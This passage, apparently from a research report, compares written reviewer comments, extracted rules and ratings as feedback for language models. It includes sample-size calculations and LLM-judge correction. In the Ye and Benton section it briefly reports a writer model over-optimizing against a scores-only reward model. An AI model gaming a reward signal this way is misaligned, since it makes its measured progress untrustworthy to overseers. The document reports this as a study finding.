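Turning comments into rules takes work, so a team should also check whether the rule does better than the unedited comment. Asada and colleagues tested this with five rules that contain exceptions. For each rule, they prepared two matched pairs of code changes based on real files. One change in each pair had a problem that the review should report. In the first pair, the other change was identical except that the rule's condition no longer held. In the second, it was identical except that the rule's exception applied.

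The same model reviewed each of the 20 cases under three conditions: with no extra knowledge, with the reviewer's original thread, and with the extracted rule. One of the researchers scored the reviews against criteria written in advance, without being told what the model had received. However, some reviews revealed this by mentioning that no rules had been provided.

| What the model received | Problems detected | Forbidden changes demanded, condition not met | Forbidden changes demanded, exception held |
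|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| The original thread | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| The extracted rule | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The original thread was often enough without the stored rule. In one thread, a reviewer had only asked a colleague to write out "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it. Given that comment, the model objected to a variable called bk, which the thread doesn't mention. In the two cases that the model solved only with the rule, it had described the underlying problem when given the thread but left out a detail that the criteria required.

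Scores of eight out of ten with the thread and ten out of ten with the rule don't show that the rule works better. Because the model reviewed the same cases each time, the comparison depends on the *discordant* cases, where one version succeeded and the other failed. There were two, and both favored the rule. If the thread and the rule were equally good, both cases would favor the rule a quarter of the time and the thread a quarter of the time, so a split this lopsided would occur by chance half the time (exact two-sided p = 0.5). Even if every discordant case favored the same version, it would take at least six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

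The evidence that some knowledge is better than none is stronger. With the rule, the model solved seven cases that it missed without help, and it missed none that it had solved without help (p = 0.016). With the thread, it solved five such cases (p = 0.06). The mid-p version of the test, which is less strict, lowers the p-value for the thread to 0.03 and the one for the comparison between rule and thread to 0.25. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends this version for small paired tests with yes-or-no results. Neither version accounts for several cases coming from the same rule, so the real uncertainty is greater.

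The exception cases suggest an advantage for rules, since the model called for a forbidden change in four of five cases with the thread and two of five with the rule. People discussing one piece of code often have no reason to mention exceptions. But the difference could be luck, and the test may have favored the rule. In two of the five cases, the researchers couldn't confirm the exception from the code alone, so those cases partly tested whether the model followed the rule's own text. The low figure with no knowledge is less impressive because the model also missed most of the real problems in that condition.

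#### How many cases a team needs

Suppose the original comment really leads to success in 80% of cases and the rule in 90%. If the team tests them on separate, independent sets of cases, the number it needs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1] / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The team would need about 200 cases per arm, 20 times as many as Asada and colleagues had for detection.

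Using the same cases in both arms requires fewer, because a hard case is then hard for both. If d is the share of cases that are discordant, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.1²) / 0.1²

If results with and without the rule differ in 10% of cases, always in the rule's favor, the team needs about 71 cases for a paired test. If they differ in 15% of cases, it needs about 110. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared paired and unpaired designs on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The paired design needed fewer cases by a median factor of 2.15, which would reduce 196 cases to about 91.

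These figures assume that every case adds new information. Ten versions of "show revenue by region" add much less than ten different revenue questions. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of neighboring pairs in a top-ten model ranking that the test results couldn't reliably separate rose from four to six out of nine.

Large effects are much easier to establish. If the data team's model used the certified view for two of ten revenue requests without the rule and for all ten with it, the eight requests with different results would give p = 0.008. A small test can therefore show that a rule works, even if it can't show whether careful wording improved it.

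### A test for the data team

The data team's test needs requests where the rule applies, requests where it only seems to apply, and exceptions. As in the Kleene study, the team can keep most of the wording the same and change only the details that determine whether the rule applies.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | "What was our revenue in each region in May?" | The query uses the certified view |
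| Near miss | "How many orders did each region place in May?" | The query stays as it would be without the rule |
| Exception | "How many orders did customers cancel in each region in May?" | The query uses the raw table |

Agent Skills' *Optimizing descriptions* is a guide to writing the short descriptions that tell an agent when to load a set of instructions. It suggests testing a description on 8 to 10 requests that should trigger the instructions and 8 to 10 that shouldn't, running each request three times. According to the guide, the most valuable requests in the second group are near misses, which closely resemble requests that should trigger the instructions. An unrelated request, such as one about the weather, would test nothing. The guide also recommends setting aside about 40% of the requests while revising the description, then using them to check the final wording. Repeated runs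 make the result for a request more reliable, but they don't count as extra cases.

Exceptions need their own test cases because they can make rules much harder to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify every safety rule that a conversation violated. The best model, GPT-5.5, found the exact set in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% after the researchers added exceptions and conditional requirements. The measure is strict, since one mistake on a long list counts as failure. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which looked at exceptions to professional rules, only 3.5% of the relevant responses missed an exception that applied, and 1.3% used one that didn't. The data team's result will depend on how clearly its exception is worded, so the team should test that wording directly.

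#### What to compare

The team should run the same cases in four arms.

| Arm | What the model has | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Only the request | Whether the model needs the rule |
| Raw comment | The reviewer's unedited comment | Whether rewriting the comment helped |
| Stored rule | The approved rule | Whether the rule works |
| Ratings-trained | Training on ratings of the same outputs, without comments | Whether written reasons did more than ratings |

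In the raw-comment arm, the team should keep the sentence "And this report is for Q3" in the comment and ask the model about other quarters. If the model then restricts a May report to Q3, the stored rule's advantage comes from leaving that sentence out.

The ratings-trained arm is the hardest to make fair. It should start from the same model as the other arms and use ratings of the same outputs by the same reviewers. A few ratings of revenue queries would teach a model very little, so the team should use all its past reviews, and give the stored-rule arm every rule drawn from them. The team should also record how long the reviewers spent, because ratings are quicker to give than written feedback. If the team can't change the model's weights, it could train a small reward model to pick the best of several drafts. The other arms would then need the same number of drafts and a similar way to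 choose among them, or any improvement from the extra drafts would be wrongly attributed to the ratings.

This comparison changes both the kind of feedback and how the model receives it, since the rule is placed in the model's context while the ratings are used in training. Adding a condition where the model sees past outputs and their ratings in its context, but no reasons, would help separate the two effects.

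#### Checking the judge

The team may need an LLM judge when a program can't check the result, such as whether an explanation is clear. It should measure how accurate that judge is. In the Kleene study, a model and a researcher both scored 42 of the detection criteria and agreed on 31. The model was more lenient in 10 of the 11 disagreements.

High agreement wouldn't be enough either, because the judge's few mistakes may all favor one version. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, a judge whose agreement with people was "almost perfect" by the usual standard (a kappa of 0.81) still led to false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. In another example, with constructed data, instructions to write more plainly appeared to make no difference because the judge preferred longer answers. Correcting for this with people's scores for just 15 answers per version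 showed an improvement. A team with many stored style rules could easily run into the same problem.

Arawjo recommends choosing answers for human review at random, preferably at least 30 per arm and never fewer than 15. When every arm handles the same requests, people should review answers to the same requests in each. The team should tune the judge on separate answers, since a judge adjusted to fit the reviewed answers will look more accurate than it is.

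The team can then use the human scores to correct the judge's results. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 200 answers in the stored-rule arm. People review 30 of those answers and pass 24, while the judge passed 27 of the same 30. The judge's pass rate was 10 percentage points too high on that sample, so the corrected rate for the arm is 80%. If the judge passes 80% in the raw-comment arm and people agree with it there, the stored rule's apparent lead disappears. With 30 human scores, this correction has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the team needs more human scores to detect small differences. Arawjo's software uses a more refined version, which gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict human scores poorly.

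When the team reruns its cases on a new model, it should also run them without the guidance. If the model passes every case that way, the team can probably retire the rule. Asada and colleagues similarly suggest treating extracted rules as provisional and reassessing them in use, although they haven't tested such a policy.

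## Whether written reasons beat ratings

A fair comparison between written reasons and ratings gives both the same reviewer time, number of outputs to review, base model, training method, and final judge. A difference in any of these can change the results, whichever type of feedback is used. Neither Agent Learning from Human Feedback nor the Kleene study tested ratings, so they can't show whether written reasons work better.

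A comparison of written reasons with ratings can't give both the same reviewing time and the same number of outputs, because explaining a verdict takes longer than giving one. How much longer depends mainly on how hard the outputs are to read. CH-Wang and colleagues timed annotators on pairs of long, difficult answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average, or 455 when annotators also marked passages and gave reasons. At Apple, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, had 21 professional designers review pictures of app screens. The designers needed about 12 seconds to choose between two screens and 87 seconds to comment on one. In an hour, a reviewer could therefore judge about nine pairs of long answers, or eight with reasons. The same hour would allow about 290 choices between screens but comments on only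 41.

SQL queries are probably more like the long answers. If the data team's reviewer needs three minutes to check a query and another 30 seconds to explain what is wrong, they can rate 20 queries or comment on 17 in an hour. Comparing ratings and comments on equal numbers of outputs would therefore be nearly fair for this team, but for the designers it would hide most of the extra time that comments take.

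Studies also differ in whether written reasons replace ratings or accompany them. A study that finds a choice with a reason more useful than a choice alone doesn't show that a team could collect only the reason.

### Critiques and scores from the same expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton tried to get the most out of a limited number of expert reviews. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a research proposal. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert. It wrote a critique of each output it reviewed, then scored the output from 0 to 100.

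The expert reviewed only some of the outputs. A reward model, based on the same small model as the writer, graded the rest. Training went in rounds:

1. The expert reviews a batch of the writer's outputs.
2. The reward model learns from these reviews.
3. The writer trains against the reward model's scores.
4. The expert reviews a batch of the writer's new outputs, and the process repeats.

Ye and Benton measured each method by how much of the achievable gain it recovered. To find that gain, they let the expert score every output during training, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. A method that improved stories by 31 points would therefore recover about 80% of the gain.

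| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the expert's grading prompt but no expert reviews to learn from | 8% | 39% |
| Improving the writer's prompt with the expert's feedback | 0% | 25% |
| Rubrics in the reward model's context | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on full feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer reviews, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
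| Expert scores for every output | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |

The savings in the table are relative to an expert who scores every output, which hardly any team would ask of a person. Ordinary RLHF also uses a reward model to avoid this, so a reward model trained only on scores is a more useful comparison. Ye and Benton trained one for stories, with as many reviews as their largest full-feedback run used. In every round, the writer over-optimized against it within 200 steps, whereas rounds of 800 steps with the full-feedback reward model still produced the full gain. Fresh reviews brought the scores-only model back into agreement with the expert each time, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

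They also tested whether they could train the reward model without the expert's scores. They showed it the expert's critique, had it write its own assessment and score, discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, and trained it on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gain on stories, whether or not they also showed it the expert's score. Reviewers who explain what is wrong may therefore not need to give a numerical score as well.

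The comparison with scores alone doesn't show how much of the difference came from the expert's words, because the two reward models also worked differently. The full-feedback model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The scores-only model had an extra output layer that produced a number directly, and it was trained with a different loss function. Reasoning in writing may make a reward model harder to fool, whatever feedback it was trained on. A better test would use a reward model that also reasons in writing but learns only from scores, for example by training on its own written assessments whose final scores were close to the expert's.

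The expert was also an AI model, which can write thousands of detailed critiques without getting tired or careless. Its scores for the same story varied by four to five points. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. The large differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Most teams would also struggle to collect enough reviews. Fine-tuning the reward model on a small batch lowered its agreement with the expert, so even the smallest run began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 each round. At two minutes per review, the first 3,000 would take one person 100 hours.

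A team with 50 comments would have to use something like the rubrics, which did much worse. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than a reward model that had learned nothing from the expert. But a rule like "revenue queries use the certified view" is easy to put into a rubric, unlike the quality of a story, so the 35% figure is weak evidence of how well rubrics would work for such rules.

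### Feedback on part of an output

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write answers and then rewrite them, correcting the passages that human annotators disliked, one at a time. They then trained one copy of Llama on the annotators' choices between answers and another on the rewrites, treating each rewrite as better than the version before it.

Four people compared the resulting models' answers. The researchers summarized the results as Elo scores, a system from chess in which the gap between two scores gives an expected win rate:

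expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The model trained on rewrites scored 1634 and the one trained on choices scored 1465, a gap of 169 points that corresponds to a win rate of 73%. However, the four judges made only 263 comparisons among seven models, using 40 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate between 51% and 81%. An LLM judge that made 2,898 comparisons put the gap at 253 points, a win rate of 81%.

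The rewrites also provided more training pairs (1,303 against 277), but this doesn't explain the lead, because the model trained on rewrites still scored 1620 with only 277 pairs. The training methods also differed. The model trained on rewrites was first fine-tuned on the finished rewrites, and it then learned with a different loss function, because the researchers chose whichever loss worked best for each kind of data. The fine-tuning alone didn't improve the score (1377, against 1383 for the original model), though it may have made the later training more effective.

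It is harder to tell whether the reasons mattered. Annotators gave most of them by ticking boxes, and the reasons affected the model only through the rewrites. The study did not test what happened when Llama rewrote its answers without knowing what the annotators disliked. Scheurer and colleagues ran such a test on summaries and found that rewriting alone brought most of the improvement. Rewriting may likewise explain some of the lead over training on choices.

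The Apple study is the fairest of these comparisons. Wu and colleagues gave the designers 10.5 minutes with each of four tools, which let them choose the better of two screens, comment on a screen, comment on marked areas of it, or edit the design themselves. A language model turned both kinds of comments into revised screens. The researchers then trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, in the same way on each kind of feedback, and six judges compared the results without knowing which model had produced them.

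| Feedback | Amount collected in equal time | Judges agreed on which screen was better | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of all the models |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Comments on marked areas | 181 | 63.6% | Best of all the models |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

Having seven times as many choices did not make up for their poor quality. The judges agreed with the designers' choices about as often as expected by chance, partly because the researchers had already removed the worst screens, leaving only options that were close in quality.

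Comments without marked areas also failed to improve the model. They averaged 87 characters, against 42 for comments on marked areas, but were vaguer. A typical one was "the screen has poor information hierarchy", while a designer who had marked an area might write "make this text larger". The language model could carry out the second request much more easily. Wu and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of general comments, so this result may already be out of date.

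The judges were members of the research team, and each model took part in only about 135 comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error of roughly eight points. The result for marked areas held up when the researchers used the same reward model to train two other models. One of these, Qwen3-Coder, beat GPT-5, even though the reward model had learned from just 181 annotated screens.

#### Locating a fault without words

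If marking the place matters so much, rating the right part might work as well as writing a reason. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) provides some evidence. An agent had to learn a hidden path across a grid with landmarks such as a clock and a couch. The 26 participants could see the path. After each attempt, they either wrote a comment, which GPT-4o translated into labels for particular squares, or chose the better of two attempts. The researchers also simulated perfect ratings, both for whole attempts and for each step.

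| Feedback over four rounds | Agents that learned the exact path |
|---|---|
| Choice between two attempts | 0% |
| Perfect rating of each whole attempt | 0% |
| Comments, without guidelines | 0% |
| Comments, with guidelines on what to write | 25.5% |
| Perfect rating of each step | 25.0% |

Comments written without guidelines did about as well as choices. People wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", even though the agent couldn't see the path or the star. When people were given a short list of guidelines, such as referring to step numbers or landmarks, their comments did clearly better than choices.

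Perfect ratings of each step did as well as the guided comments and led to less than half the error of perfect ratings of whole attempts. Much of the advantage of comments may therefore come from showing which part was wrong. If the data team's reviewer has no time to write, clicking on the faulty line of a query would be more useful than giving the whole query a thumbs down.

Written feedback can describe something the model hasn't tried, which ratings of existing outputs can't do. "Go above the clock" directs the agent to a square it may never have visited. After one round, guided comments had reduced the error by 42%, more than perfect ratings of each step had. The ratings had overtaken the comments only by the fourth round. If the data team's model has never used the certified view, the reviewer could reject a hundred of its queries on the raw table without revealing that the view exists.

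Martín-Urcelay and colleagues kept the number of rounds equal, but not the time participants spent. Their grid, which had a known correct path, is also far simpler than most work. They saw a similar advantage with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's Cube, after ten comments or ten choices. They have not yet tried the method on language models.

### When examples are few

Written reasons seem to have the largest advantage over ratings when there are few examples. Databricks tested this with MemAlign, its system for teaching LLM judges, by giving the judge only labels, only written feedback, or both. Feedback had a slight lead with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. The company concludes that experts who have time for only a handful of examples should probably explain their reasoning, and that otherwise "labels alone could be sufficient".

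This comparison is fairer than most in one respect, because every version used the same judge model and memory system. But it covers only one criterion (whether an answer interprets technical jargon correctly) and one judge model, and it doesn't account for the experts' time. Databricks also sells the product, but a company promoting a method based on written feedback has little reason to understate the method's advantage over labels.

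Two larger experiments with people found the same pattern. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked 450 participants to make 20 choices each in moral dilemmas and 449 to make 20 choices each between movies. After each choice, some participants saw what a model had inferred from it about how much they valued three qualities, such as a movie's emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then measured how well the model predicted choices it hadn't seen, with and without these corrections.

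| Correction | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 (no significant change) |
| Change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the predictions with and without corrections converged. Making corrections in addition to the choices took extra time, and the experiment doesn't show that this was a better use of the time than making more choices. The corrections also adjusted statements that a model had drafted, which is easier than writing a reason from scratch.

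Participants preferred the written summaries of their tastes that included their corrections, even in the one case where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. A team's reviewers may likewise approve a list of stored instructions because it sounds like them, even though it predicts their verdicts no better than the previous list. Only a test on outputs they have already judged would reveal this.

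Most of a team's rules come up too rarely to get past the early part of these curves. The data team may see hundreds of revenue queries a year, which could be enough for ratings to catch up, but it might see only three year-end adjustments. For a rule that applies so rarely, the model may have only the reviewer's explanation to learn from.

#### Preferences with machine-written reasons

Earlier work added reasons to pairwise preferences without asking anyone to write them. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, told a language model which of two answers had won and had it explain why. They then added a term to the DPO loss:

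loss = DPO loss − γ log p(reason | request, W preferred to L)

The new term rewards the model for being able to produce the explanation, and γ sets the term's weight. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time. When the pairs included reasons, 3,000 were enough, and the win rate later rose above 66%. GPT-4o judged the answers.

In the main experiments, the explanations came from the same 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers were training, so they contained no knowledge from a reviewer beyond the choice itself. The gain must have come from how the model used the preferences, and the explanations probably helped it identify the differences that mattered. On the same dataset, for instance, the ordinary DPO model's answers had grown much longer, and the model trained with reasons wrote answers less than a fifth as long as those.

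This is evidence that explanations can make training more efficient, but not that human reviewers should write them. The study also shows that the results depend heavily on the quality of the reasons. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each was attached to the wrong pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons that stated the opposite of the truth won 10%. Ordinary DPO, which uses no reasons, did much better than either against models trained on correct reasons, so training on bad reasons can be worse than training on ratings alone.

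### The case for ratings

Developers can collect ratings from people who would never write a comment, because rating is quick. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes this as a way to learn from users with little extra effort, but notes that nobody checks the quality of their choices. It proposes a statistical model of how users choose, which developers can use to filter out unreliable data. Filtering comments this way would be much harder because each one is different.

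Ratings are also easy to combine. If each reviewer picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. Written comments can't be counted this way. Someone has to merge them, and a model doing so may add reasons that no reviewer gave, as happened with Kleene's rules. But combining votes only helps if each is better than chance. Independent judges matched the designers' choices 49% of the time, so collecting more of those choices would mostly have added noise.

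Reviewers can use numbers to show how much a fault matters, which comments often leave out. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that pairwise choices can't reliably identify the best model because they don't record how much better one response is than another. It also found that adding scores to preference training helped models prioritize the improvements that mattered most. Suppose the data team compares two models on two requests. For a revenue report, model A uses the right table and model B uses the wrong one. For a customer list, model B uses slightly clearer column names. Pairwise choices give each model one win, but if the reviewer scores the reports 9 and 2 and the lists 6 and 7, A leads by 15 points to 9. This argument favors scores over choices, but it also applies to comments, because "wrong table" and "unclear column name" look equally serious in a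 list of faults unless the reviewer says otherwise.

The most interesting argument for ratings is that people recognize quality they can't describe. An editor may know that a paragraph is dull without being able to explain why, and may invent a reason if pressed for one. The experiment in which people justified answers they had rejected shows how easily this happens. Reviewers who give only a rating don't have to invent a reason.

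Ye and Benton's results partly fit this argument. Training on expert scores for every output produced the full gain, while rubrics drawn from the expert's feedback never produced more than about 35% of it, which suggests that a good deal of the expert's judgment couldn't be put into a rubric. But fine-tuning on thousands of full critiques also produced the full gain, so examples of an expert's reasoning can apparently teach things that a summary leaves out. The designers at Apple also found it hard to state what makes a good screen, yet a model trained on their direct edits did better than one trained on their choices. When people can't explain what they want, asking them to demonstrate it may work better than asking for a rating.

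#### Where ratings won

Some studies did find that ratings worked better. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write summaries by placing feedback before each one. Luo and colleagues later used a similar method for their feedback-conditional policy. In one version, the feedback was one of five words, from "Horrible" to "Excellent", based on scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. In another, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote free-form comments.

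The version with five words matched a model trained by ordinary RLHF, winning 50% of comparisons, while using about a sixth as many training prompts. The version with free comments won only 33% and was no better than the model before training. A word like "Excellent" is still a rating, so ratings clearly beat comments here under nearly the same training method.

The likely cause was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the comments. Abadal Lloret and colleagues noticed that it sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. The ratings also had the benefit of human preferences, unlike the comments. When Luo and colleagues used a newer model to provide both comments and scores, the two worked about equally well. Abadal Lloret and colleagues' result is best read as a warning about inconsistent comments, which human reviewers also write.

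Scheurer and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries also favored ratings, though only the reward model had 64 summaries of each post to choose from.

#### Using both

A team can use both written critiques and preferences. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained reward models on a few human critiques and many preferences without critiques, and these models did better than ones trained on preferences alone. The comparisons used the same pairs with and without critiques, so they don't show whether spending the critique money on more preferences would have helped as much.

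The data team could divide the work in a similar way. Analysts who use the model could give quick ratings, and the reviewer could write reasons only for queries that get low ratings or that the analysts disagree about. The team could then check the rules drawn from those reasons against the remaining ratings.

### Comparisons on a team's own standards

None of these studies meets all five conditions.

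| Study | Reviewers' time | Outputs reviewed | Base model | Training method | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Benton, feedback or scores only | No human reviewers | Equal | Same | Different kinds of reward model | The AI expert |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 9% more for reasons | Equal | Same | Different loss, and extra fine-tuning for reasons | Four people |
| Wu and colleagues | Equal | Seven times as many choices as comments | Same | Same | Six of the researchers |
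| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | Not held equal | One attempt per comment, two per choice | Same | Different ways of updating the reward model | The known correct path |
| Databricks, MemAlign | Not held equal | Equal | Same | Same | Scores in a public dataset |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | More for corrections | Equal | Same | Same, plus the corrections | Participants' other choices |
| Just and colleagues | No human-written reasons | Equal | Same | Same, plus the reasons | GPT-4o |
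| Abadal Lloret and colleagues, comments or five words | No human-written comments | Fewer for comments | Same | Nearly the same | GPT-4 |

The Apple study comes closest to a fair comparison because only the number of outputs differs, which is unavoidable when each method gets the same amount of time. Written reasons beat ratings when designers attached the reasons to part of the screen, but otherwise made no clear difference.

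No published study appears to compare reasons with ratings on a real team's standards either. The designers at Apple worked for one company, but the researchers asked them and the judges which screens were better designed, not which followed the company's conventions. Databricks had suitable internal data from Flo Health, which medical experts had annotated on 12 criteria. It tested MemAlign on that data but compared labels with feedback only on the public dataset about jargon.

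This gap matters because the tasks in these studies mostly concern general quality. A language model has already learned roughly what makes a clear summary or an attractive screen, so a rating only has to steer it toward that. But it can't have learned in advance that one company counts revenue from one particular view. Written reasons should have a larger advantage for standards like that, which the model can't infer from general knowledge but a reviewer can state in one sentence. They may have a smaller advantage, or none, for a house style that everyone on the team recognizes but can't define. Both predictions follow from how the methods work, and a team could test them with its own reviewers, but no one has published such a test.
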